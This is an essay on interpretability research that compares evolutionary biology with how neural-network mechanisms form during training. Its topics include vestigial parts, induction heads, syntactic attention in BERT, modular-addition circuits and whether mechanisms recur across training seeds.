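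Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that biologists should still look for a use first, because they can test a proposed use, whereas chance is the explanation left when such proposals fail. Daniel Dennett later pointed out that architects have several ways to fill the corners under a dome, so even the spandrels of San Marco involved a choice.

A spandrel comes along with something useful. Constructive neutral evolution, a theory that Arlin Stoltzfus set out in 1999, holds that organisms can also acquire complicated mechanisms that make them no fitter. It works like this:

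1. Protein A happens to bind to protein B in a way that would make up for a certain defect in B. B doesn't have the defect, so this makes no difference.
2. A mutation gives B the defect. Because A compensates for it, selection does not remove the mutation.
3. The organism now needs both proteins for a job that B used to do alone.

The process is hard to reverse. Suppose B can work alone only if it has a particular DNA letter at each of ten sites. Once A has made this unnecessary, mutations can change the letters freely, and in the long run each site will have the right letter about a quarter of the time. The chance that all ten are right is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

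Gregory Finnigan, Joseph Thornton and colleagues reported a likely case in 2012. A ring in one of the cell's molecular pumps is made of two kinds of protein in most complex organisms but three in fungi. The researchers reconstructed an ancestral protein and put it into yeast, where it could replace two of the three modern ones. After the ancestral gene duplicated, each copy lost some of the ancestor's ability to fit next to other parts of the ring, so the ring came to need both. These losses are enough to explain the extra part without any improvement in the pump.

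If something similar happens in training, a mechanism's complexity is no evidence that the complexity was useful. An intricate mechanism might lower the loss no more than a simple one would have.

### By-products in a trained network

Mutation keeps altering DNA that has no effect on fitness, whereas gradient descent does not change a weight if doing so would not affect the loss. Weight decay, if developers use it, gradually shrinks such a weight toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by 0.01% per step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps and is close to zero after 100,000. A by-product is therefore most likely to survive if it shares weights with something useful.

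Training can nevertheless make a network depend on more parts than it needs. Take two parts that supply the same signal, x, to the next layer, which adds them together:

output = a × x + b × x

Suppose two parts of a network contribute a and b to its output, and the loss depends only on a + b. A network with a = 1 and b = 0 then has the same loss as one where both are 0.5. Weight decay favours the second network, because it shrinks the difference between a and b while the loss keeps their sum fixed. Switching off the first part of that network halves its output, so a researcher might conclude that the part was necessary. But a network trained without it would have done just as well. This example shows how training could have a counterpart to constructive neutral evolution, but not how often this happens.

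To tell a by-product from a working part, researchers need to compare what happens when they remove it at different times:

| Structure | Removed at an early checkpoint | Removed from the finished model | Prevented throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part in use | Harmful once the part has formed | Harmful | Harmful, unless the model finds a substitute |
| Vestige | Harmful | Harmless, unless other parts have become entangled with it | Harmful only if later parts needed it in order to form |
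| By-product | Harmless, unless entangled | Harmless, unless entangled | Harmless or even helpful |

In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, which makes them look essential. But Saphra told Quanta Magazine that networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from developing. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about how to make AI research more scientific, cites later work by Ranadive and colleagues that identified these neurons as a remnant of early training.

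### From word counts to sentences

Language models change so much during training that they plausibly contain vestiges too. Early in training, they behave like n-gram models, which predict a word from how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in a collection of text. If "strong" appears 200 times in the text and "tea" follows it 12 times, a bigram model (n = 2) gives "tea" a probability of 0.06 after "strong". A unigram model (n = 1) uses only each word's overall frequency.

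Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with 124 million weights and saved 222 checkpoints of each. Completions of "This is" from different checkpoints show how the models progressed:

| Training step | Completion |
|---|---|
| 0 | Random tokens, including "liqueur", "trophies" and "Jakarta" |
| 100 | A row of commas |
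| 1,000 | "a few of the first of the same of the world's the most" and so on |
| 10,000 | "a great way to make a difference in your life." |
| 1,000,000 | A sentence about a home for sale in North Vancouver |

At step 100, 99.8 per cent of the tokens in the models' completions were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5 per cent of completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' predictions most resembled those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and then those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in that order. Trott's *How a model got its weights* reports that later studies have found the same progression in models of many sizes trained on different texts.

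The models thus seem to learn bigram statistics first, which is about all that a transformer with no layers can learn. But a model could match bigram predictions without containing anything like a bigram table, so these results describe its behaviour and not its mechanism. Biderman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Chang and Bergen (2025), who found that language models develop a small subnetwork for bigrams early in training.

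The smooth fall in average loss also hides how often the loss on an individual token in a particular context drops or rises suddenly. Chang and colleagues found that predictions for frequent tokens improved earlier and were less likely to get worse later.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are a well-studied mechanism for predictions like the second "Sally" in a text about Aunt Sally. In that example, an attribution graph could not show why an attention head attended to the right word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" carries the information that "Aunt" came before it. When "Aunt" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to "Sally"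 and raises its probability as the next token.

The same circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it isn't a table of memorised phrases. It also needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the output of the first.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers throughout training. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, puts the period at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss was below 0.15 before this period and about 0.4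 afterwards, when the model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th.

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together during training because they share a common cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore modified the architecture in a way that changed when induction heads could form, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted with them. In small models, switching off the induction heads also greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as correlational.

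The history of a model can also show that a mechanism was temporary. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data where a model could get the right answer from either the context or information stored in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, but the models often came to rely on stored information instead, while the loss kept falling. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes both the rise and the fall to strategies that partly compete and partly cooperate. In-context learning stays useful for longer on real text than on this artificial data, because real text keeps including new names and phrases that a model can't have memorised. But Biderman and colleagues also cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in which language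 models relied less on induction heads for a task as they memorised it.

Researchers who examined only the last checkpoint in such a run would find little in-context learning and might conclude that the model had never developed it. If they examined only an earlier checkpoint, they could describe an induction head correctly but miss that training would soon make it obsolete.

### Suppressing a structure during training

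If a structure appears before an ability during training, that does not prove the structure caused the ability. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested for a causal link by interfering with training. They used BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Because BERT is not trained to predict the next token, the results may not carry over to models such as Claude.

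Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another "nests" to "builds". These heads developed abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, as the loss dropped steeply. Immediately afterwards, the model became much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

The researchers then trained versions of the model with an extra term in the loss:

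new loss = original loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ discourages the specialised heads and a negative λ encourages them. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs, were:

| Grammatical attention | Original loss | Score on grammar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
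| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Encouraging the heads made the grammatical improvement happen earlier, and discouraging them throughout training prevented the sudden improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. This is too strong as a general claim, because a score of 0.67 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The extra term also discourages attention to nearby words that are useful for reasons besides grammar, which may have caused some of the harm.

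The last row of the table shows that a useful structure can also hinder learning. When the researchers discouraged the heads, the model improved by some other strategy at around step 6,000. Delaying the heads briefly seems to have given the model some of the benefit of both the heads and the other strategy, although the advantage was small and was no longer significant after longer training. When the researchers delayed the heads for too long, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never happened.

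Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, compares these experiments with research on an African bird, the tawny-flanked prinia, whose eggs carry markings unique to each female. Naturalists first took the markings for camouflage. They are now thought to help the bird recognise eggs that cuckoo finches have laid in her nest. The evidence in the two cases matches up as follows:

| Evidence | Egg markings | Grammatical attention |
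|---|---|---|
| Comparison of finished cases | Species that the parasites favour have more individual markings | No correlation with performance across 25 trained models |
| Observation of development | Markings are more elaborate on continents with a longer history of parasites | The heads appear just before the improvement in grammar |
| Intervention in development | Birds introduced to islands without parasites gradually lose their markings | Discouraging the heads prevents the sudden improvement |

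Researchers who looked only at the finished models might have dismissed the heads as irrelevant. Saphra suggests that the 25 models may have differed too little in grammatical attention for an effect to show.

### Following features through training

Chen and colleagues tracked a structure they had chosen in advance. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) instead tracked large numbers of features in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activity from 32 checkpoints at once. It assigns each feature a separate vector at every checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature was present.

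Some features existed in the random starting network and gradually faded, as one would expect of leftovers with no use. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models' loss approached the lowest value possible for a predictor that uses only the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. So the models learned these frequencies before they developed most of the features that researchers now study.

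Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints came from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that first appeared at step 1,000 would have to survive almost to the end of training to pass 60 per cent. This persistence suggests that these models did not constantly replace their parts, but it does not prove that the features remained useful, since a vestige could persist too.

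In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is the order that the two-head circuit requires. But step 10,000 corresponds to about 20 billion tokens, much later than Kendiukhov reports that induction heads form. The studies used different models and measured different things, and a head may begin copying long before a middle layer has many distinct features for the patterns it copies.

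More complex features also tended to appear later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature was strongest. That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, so many features did not follow the trend.

Ge and colleagues also looked at how the smaller model chooses the verb in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that recognise phrases like "near the desk". Different features made the largest contribution at different points in training. The mechanism therefore kept changing after the model had acquired the ability, so a diagram of the final version would not show how the model first learned to do it.

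Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, looked for structures without first choosing an ability to study. They used a very small transformer with 3 million weights, two layers and 16 attention heads. They disturbed the weights of each head in turn and measured how the loss on each token in its context varied with the model's overall loss. This gave every token 16 numbers, one for each head, and tokens that depended on the heads in similar ways got similar numbers. A program then drew a two-dimensional map that placed tokens with similar numbers close together.

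At the end of training, the picture looked like a long, striped snake. It had thickened as the induction circuit formed, because tokens that the circuit helps to predict moved away from the others. The snake also had a fin made up of spaces that followed other spaces. Tokens further out on the fin tended to have more spaces before them, sometimes hundreds, which suggests that the model had learned to count them. Counting spaces could help a model predict text such as indented code.

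The induction circuit was already known, so its appearance in the picture was a check on the method. The fin was a discovery, but Wang and colleagues don't have a full explanation of how the model counts spaces, and they did not test the fin by preventing it from forming. The mapping program can also distort distances. The comparison with embryology is limited too, because an embryo develops according to inherited instructions, whereas a model's architecture and training text contain no plan for its circuits.

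### How much history does an explanation need?

Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI has to study training, because a finished model is only one moment in a longer process. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as how it produced a particular output. They propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, intervene while it is developing, and eventually design training to produce it. Developers can already predict a large model's loss fairly well from smaller models, but they can predict few other properties this way.

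A good way to answer the charge of telling just-so stories is to make predictions. In 1862 Darwin saw an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with an equally long tongue existed. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. An explanation of how training produced a circuit deserves more confidence if it likewise predicts something that nobody has yet observed.

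The opposing view is that experiments on the finished model are enough for many purposes. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution. Saphra partly accepts this view in her essay for The Gradient. She writes that some simple claims, such as which inputs activate a neuron, need no training history, and that observing training can't replace experiments for answering questions about causes.

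Her main objection to experiments on finished models is that switching off a part may cause damage because other parts have become entangled with it. This is a serious problem when the only result is a drop in performance, but less so when researchers replace a representation and correctly predict the new output. For example, swapping an addition feature made Claude 3.5 Haiku predict 1998 instead of 1995, as expected. Disturbing a vestigial part might well cause an error, but it would be unlikely to cause the specific error that researchers had predicted.

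Some "why" questions don't need the history of training either. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a unit with a threshold can't recognise a sum's last digit in one step, and their argument applies however training went. It doesn't explain why the model also estimates the size of the answer along a separate path. The order in which the two paths developed might help explain that.

Studying a model's training history and switching off its parts work best together. Trott and a colleague studied how small models distinguish the meat in "marinated lamb" from the animal in "friendly lamb". In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million weights, two attention heads began to attend to the word that determines the meaning just as the model became able to distinguish the two. When the researchers switched off these heads at every checkpoint, performance didn't change early in training, before the model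 had the ability, but it fell later. The effect was weaker in larger models, where other heads could do some of the same work. Trott cautions that the heads may have simpler or broader functions than distinguishing meanings, and their training history alone can't show whether they do.

Such studies require checkpoints, which developers rarely release for their largest models. Outside researchers therefore can't check when Claude's mechanisms for addition or rhyme formed, or whether the model used other mechanisms first.

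Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, come closer than most to the kind of theory that Biderman and colleagues want. They studied a simplified task and a modified two-layer transformer, and proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of these directions accounted for the formation of an induction head. They also found that the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length should therefore make the head take about four times as long to appear, a prediction researchers can test before they know what the finished model will contain.

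## Would the same mechanisms appear if training were repeated?

A rule for how quickly an induction head forms is useful only if induction heads form again in the next training run. Interpretability researchers can spend months on one model, and developers often replace it within a year. If training again on the same text would produce different mechanisms, each finding describes only one set of weights, and researchers have to start over with every new model. Mechanisms that keep appearing would let researchers use work on a small open model to guide the study of a larger one.

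### Replaying the tape

Biologists have long argued about a similar question. Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his prediction that evolution would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". He called this dependence on past events contingency. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* suggests that contingency may arise because some mutations help only organisms that already carry certain others, so earlier mutations influence which later ones spread.

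The main evidence against Gould is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image, although their common ancestor had no such eye. Simon Conway Morris, in *Evolution* (2010), adds that bacteria and archaea, two groups of microbes, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Such cases show that evolution can repeat itself, but not how often it does, because nobody can count the lineages that might have evolved the same solution and didn't.

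In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. They live on glucose, but their flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. All twelve populations became better at growing on glucose. But *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that only one had evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years, and that it was still the only one after 30.

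In 2008, Zachary Blount and colleagues tested whether that population had been lucky enough to get a very rare mutation. They revived frozen samples from different points in its history and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations had apparently made it more likely to evolve.

The long wait also depended on the conditions in the flasks. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, refer to earlier experiments in which their group selected directly for citrate use and obtained 46 independent mutants, some within about a dozen generations. How readily an ability evolves can therefore depend on the kind of selection.

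The answer to Gould's question also depends on what biologists compare. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* describes viruses whose history influenced their genes but not their traits. Researchers can compare language models' behaviour (their outputs), algorithms (the steps that produce the outputs) or components (the particular neurons, attention heads and features that carry out those steps).

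### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is one of the tasks that researchers have trained models on most often and studied most closely. In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap round at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums until it could also do the rest (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They then used its weights and activations to work out how it did the addition.

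The network places numbers on circles, as GPT-J does for ordinary addition. A whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far round the circle each unit moves:

angle of a = 360° × k × a / 113

If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, the attention and MLP layers work out the cosine and sine of A + B. The cosine comes from the identity that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected GPT-J of using, and the sine from a similar one:

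sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The network then scores every possible answer by comparing its angle, C, with the combined angle:

score = cos(A + B − C)

At frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is the position of 37, so 37 gets the highest possible score of 1.

Some wrong answers come very close to 1 on a single circle, so the network adds up the scores from five. If all five have equal weight, the totals for the right answer and three wrong ones are:

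| Possible answer to 100 + 50 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14, a step of eight goes almost exactly once around the circle, so 45 lands nearly on top of 37. At frequency 35, the two numbers land on opposite sides.

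When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, the loss rose considerably. When they removed everything except those five, it fell by 70 per cent. They then repeated the training with four other random seeds:

| Run | Frequencies the network used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
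| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five networks used the same trigonometric steps, but each used a different set of frequencies. All five had memorised their training examples by about step 1,400, but the general mechanism took a different amount of time to form in each network.

The task favors no frequency over another. If a + b = c modulo 113, then 5a + 5b = 5c modulo 113 too, so multiplying every number by 5 relabels the numbers without changing the problem. This relabelling turns each frequency into a different one. Which frequencies the network uses must therefore depend on the starting weights or the choice of training examples.

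### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the network's design could change more than the frequencies. They call the method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock. Their alternative, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which usually lies somewhere inside it. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line it is on. The two methods give different scores:

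Clock: cos(A + B − C)

Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor makes the Pizza fail when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The extra factor is zero for such pairs, so every possible answer gets the same score. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

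Zhong and colleagues studied networks that add numbers modulo 59. In one network, they replaced the trained attention pattern with a constant one. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. The network's accuracy was 33 per cent when they kept only one of its circles and 91 per cent when they kept three. A standard transformer got every sum right with three circles.

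They then trained many transformers with mixtures of trained and constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the Pizza, while those with mostly trained attention tended to use the Clock. The switch was fairly abrupt, and wider networks needed a larger share of trained attention to use the Clock. Both methods could reach perfect accuracy, so nobody could have told from accuracy alone which one a network used.

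Not every model arranged the numbers in a circle. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" and cites seven studies that report it.

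### Why some frequencies survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied what determines which frequencies a network learns. When numbers wrap around at 59, there are 29 possible frequencies, each corresponding to a circle. The random starting weights contain a faint version of every circle, but usually only three to five remain after training.

The researchers took ten sets of starting values and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other random choices. The stronger a circle was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When they strengthened or weakened one circle before training, it nearly always survived if it was much stronger than the rest and rarely survived if it was much weaker. Circles that grew faster in the first few steps, or shrank more slowly, were also more likely to survive.

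A simple classifier used a circle's early strength and growth to predict whether it would survive, and was right 83.8 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because if four out of 29 circles survive, always predicting failure would be right 86 per cent of the time. The experiment that altered the circles' strength is better evidence that the starting weights influence the outcome.

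Ding and colleagues compare the circles to species that compete for limited resources. More circles survived when the network had more dimensions for representing each number. But the circles also depend on one another. A network with only one circle left couldn't do the task, while one with three had almost no loss.

Ecologists describe predators and prey with the Lotka-Volterra equations, where x is the number of prey and y the number of predators:

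change in prey = αx − βxy

change in predators = δxy − γy

The product xy represents encounters between the two. Ding and colleagues fitted equations of this type to the strengths of the circles. The fit looked excellent, but the equations had too many adjustable terms, and their errors grew rapidly when they were used to trace the whole course of training. Simpler equations without the products worked better. In those equations, one circle's effect on another doesn't depend on how strong the other already is, whereas the number of prey that predators eat depends on how many prey there are. So the comparison with ecology is looser than the paper's title suggests.

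### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10.

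This doesn't work exactly for a prime such as 113, which has no smaller factors to divide by. But each circle still narrows down the answer approximately. In the table for 100 + 50, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes between 37, 45 and 53. Frequency 35 rules out 45, and frequency 52 rules out 53.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles a network needs for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so raising the modulus from 100 to 10,000 would roughly double it. The number of frequencies they counted in trained networks closely followed this pattern. When they replaced neurons with simple waves in networks of one to four layers, the networks remained accurate across a wide range of settings.

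The one large exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned nearly every possible frequency. Adding either a second layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same algorithm depends partly on how general a description one accepts. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two computer programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. A vague enough description would fit any two networks that add correctly. McCracken and colleagues' description is more useful because it predicts how many frequencies a network will learn and which numbers will activate a neuron.

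Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, and examined all the neurons for a given frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, as expected for the Pizza, and two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation. The two designs also looked almost identical across hundreds of newly trained networks. A third design, which passed the two numbers to the neurons separately instead of adding them, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The results are still related, because the disc is a projection of the torus.

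These measurements don't necessarily contradict those of Nanda and colleagues, who found the sine and cosine of the sum in the neurons' outputs, not their inputs. The neurons may turn the disc into a circle. But most of the evidence for a single algorithm comes from one group of researchers, and a universal account also has to explain the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles.

### Language models from different seeds

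Repeating a training run takes far more computation for a language model than for a network that learns modular addition. In 2025, Van der Wal and colleagues made it easier to compare repeated runs of language models by releasing PolyPythias, which contains ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They found that training usually followed a similar course whatever the random seed, though a few runs behaved very differently from the rest.

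Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) used these runs to measure how far apart the models' next-token probabilities were at each checkpoint. Trott describes the four phases they found. At first, all the models gave nearly uniform predictions. The predictions then quickly converged as the models learned something about the text. After that, the predictions diverged before slowly converging again. The final convergence was clearer in larger models and slow or absent in the smallest.

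Trott found a similar pattern in how Pythia models choose between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". Models trained from different seeds came to make similar choices after about half a billion to a billion tokens, then became less similar for a while. The larger models later converged again. Trott suggests, in an explanation he calls speculative, that the first convergence comes from simple word frequencies, which even small models can learn, and the divergence from different ways of generalising beyond them. The larger models may then converge on the same account of the language.

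A simpler reason to expect the last phase is that any two models close to the lowest possible loss must make similar predictions, and larger models get closer. Similar predictions therefore don't show that the models have the same mechanisms. Likewise, the two Picbreeder skulls looked the same but came from very different networks.

Seeds can also affect what a model can do, as they did for the text classifiers that Saphra's co-authors trained. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2024) in which runs near the threshold for acquiring an ability fell into separate clusters that generalised differently. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds treats their differences as noise, which researchers often do without defending the choice.

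### The same steps with different parts

Researchers have to look inside the models to find out whether the mechanisms themselves repeat. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues followed the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had found that in GPT-2, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to suppress "John", and a third group then copies the remaining name, "Mary".

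Tigges and colleagues found heads with these roles in models of different sizes. During training, a head sometimes lost its role and another took it over, but the steps stayed the same. Biderman and colleagues likewise summarise the result by saying that the high-level mechanism is consistent but the particular components are not.

This is the best evidence that an algorithm in a language model can persist when the components that carry it out change. However, the tasks were simple, and all the models came from one family and were trained on the same text. The researchers were also looking for an algorithm they already knew, which makes it easier to find similarities than to notice an unfamiliar alternative.

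Comparing languages within one model also suggests that mechanisms don't depend on every detail of the text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The attribution graphs shared many features for smallness and for opposites, and had separate features that determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the question.

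The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The languages shared one set of weights throughout training, so the model could reuse the same parts, and the overlap is not convergent evolution. But a feature that lowers the loss in many languages doesn't depend on the wording of any one of them, which is a reason to expect a similar feature in another model trained on different text, although only a comparison between models could confirm it.

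### Do models converge on the same picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes the much broader idea that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality.

One of their main tests used pictures with captions. A vision model represented each picture and a language model represented its caption. For each picture, the researchers found the other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it, and counted how many of their captions the language model also placed nearest:

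alignment = average share of nearest neighbours in common

With 1,000 pictures and ten neighbours for each, chance would give a score of about 0.01. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment or leaves major differences to explain.

In 2026, Gröger and colleagues argued that some measures of alignment between models rise with model size even if the models' representations are unrelated. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, and two with 96 layers each give 9,216, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

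To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded between the two models, and calculated the scores expected by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations disappeared. The representations were still similar in which items were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

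Even the remaining agreement is about what models represent, not how they use those representations to compute. For example, two models could both place "spider" near "ant" but use different steps to work out how many legs each animal has.

### The level at which training repeats itself

Repeated training is unlikely to put the same components in the same places. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues has 512 neurons in this layer, so it has 512 × 511 × … × 1 equivalent arrangements, a number with more than 1,100 digits. Random starting weights don't favour any of them, so there is no reason to expect neuron 200 to do the same job in two runs. Some neuron in the second network might still do that job. It is hard to check for similar matches between features, because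 sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds find different sets of features even in the same model.

Behaviour repeats most reliably across training runs, particularly in larger models and on common text. There is good evidence that algorithms also repeat on a few small tasks when the architecture and training data stay similar, but Zhong and colleagues showed that the algorithm a model learns can depend on something as specific as how freely the attention pattern may vary. Someone who finds a circuit in one Pythia model can therefore reasonably look for the same steps in another, but will have to search again for the heads that carry them out.

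The frequencies in modular addition are also contingent in a much milder sense than citrate use. Each network found a different but equally good set, and all of them learned to add, whereas only one of the twelve bacterial populations gained the ability to use citrate. The runs that fell into separate clusters near a threshold are closer to the bacterial case. Experiments on ordinary, successful runs can't show how often this happens in large language models, because developers seldom train the same large model more than once.

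## What should interpretability researchers expect to find?

If repeated training tends to reproduce the steps of a mechanism but not its parts, researchers can have some idea of what an unfamiliar model contains before studying it. The comparison with evolution suggests that they will find many specialised mechanisms and few general laws, parts that serve several tasks, and backups for important functions, and that their explanations will stay incomplete. Each expectation depends on features of evolution that training may lack, so each needs its own evidence.

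### Specialised mechanisms and shared parts

Natural selection favours whatever works in a particular organism and setting, so biology has an enormous number of mechanisms and fairly few laws that cover them all. A biologist who knows how the kidney works still has to study the liver separately. By analogy, a researcher who understands how a model adds numbers shouldn't expect this to explain how it writes rhymes.

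Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms at work on almost every prompt they examined. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the sport Michael Jordan played, one path leads from features for Jordan to "basketball". Another starts from the word "sport" and promotes the names of sports in general.

But much of the variety among organisms comes from billions of years of evolution in different environments, whereas all the mechanisms in a language model develop in one repetitive architecture on one collection of text. Models may therefore follow more general laws than organisms do. Attribution graphs and biological networks often share a pattern in which one part influences another both directly and through an intermediate. "Dallas", for example, promotes "Austin" directly as well as through "Texas". This resemblance may arise simply because every layer of a transformer can read the output of all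 earlier layers from the residual stream, so direct connections form easily alongside indirect ones.

Organisms also reuse parts. The same few signalling pathways help to build limbs, brains and guts, partly because a small genome can't hold separate instructions for each. A model has no such genomic bottleneck, so it can keep a special rule for a single case. But it has too few weights to memorise its training text, which favours reuse. We should therefore expect to find both shared parts and one-off rules.

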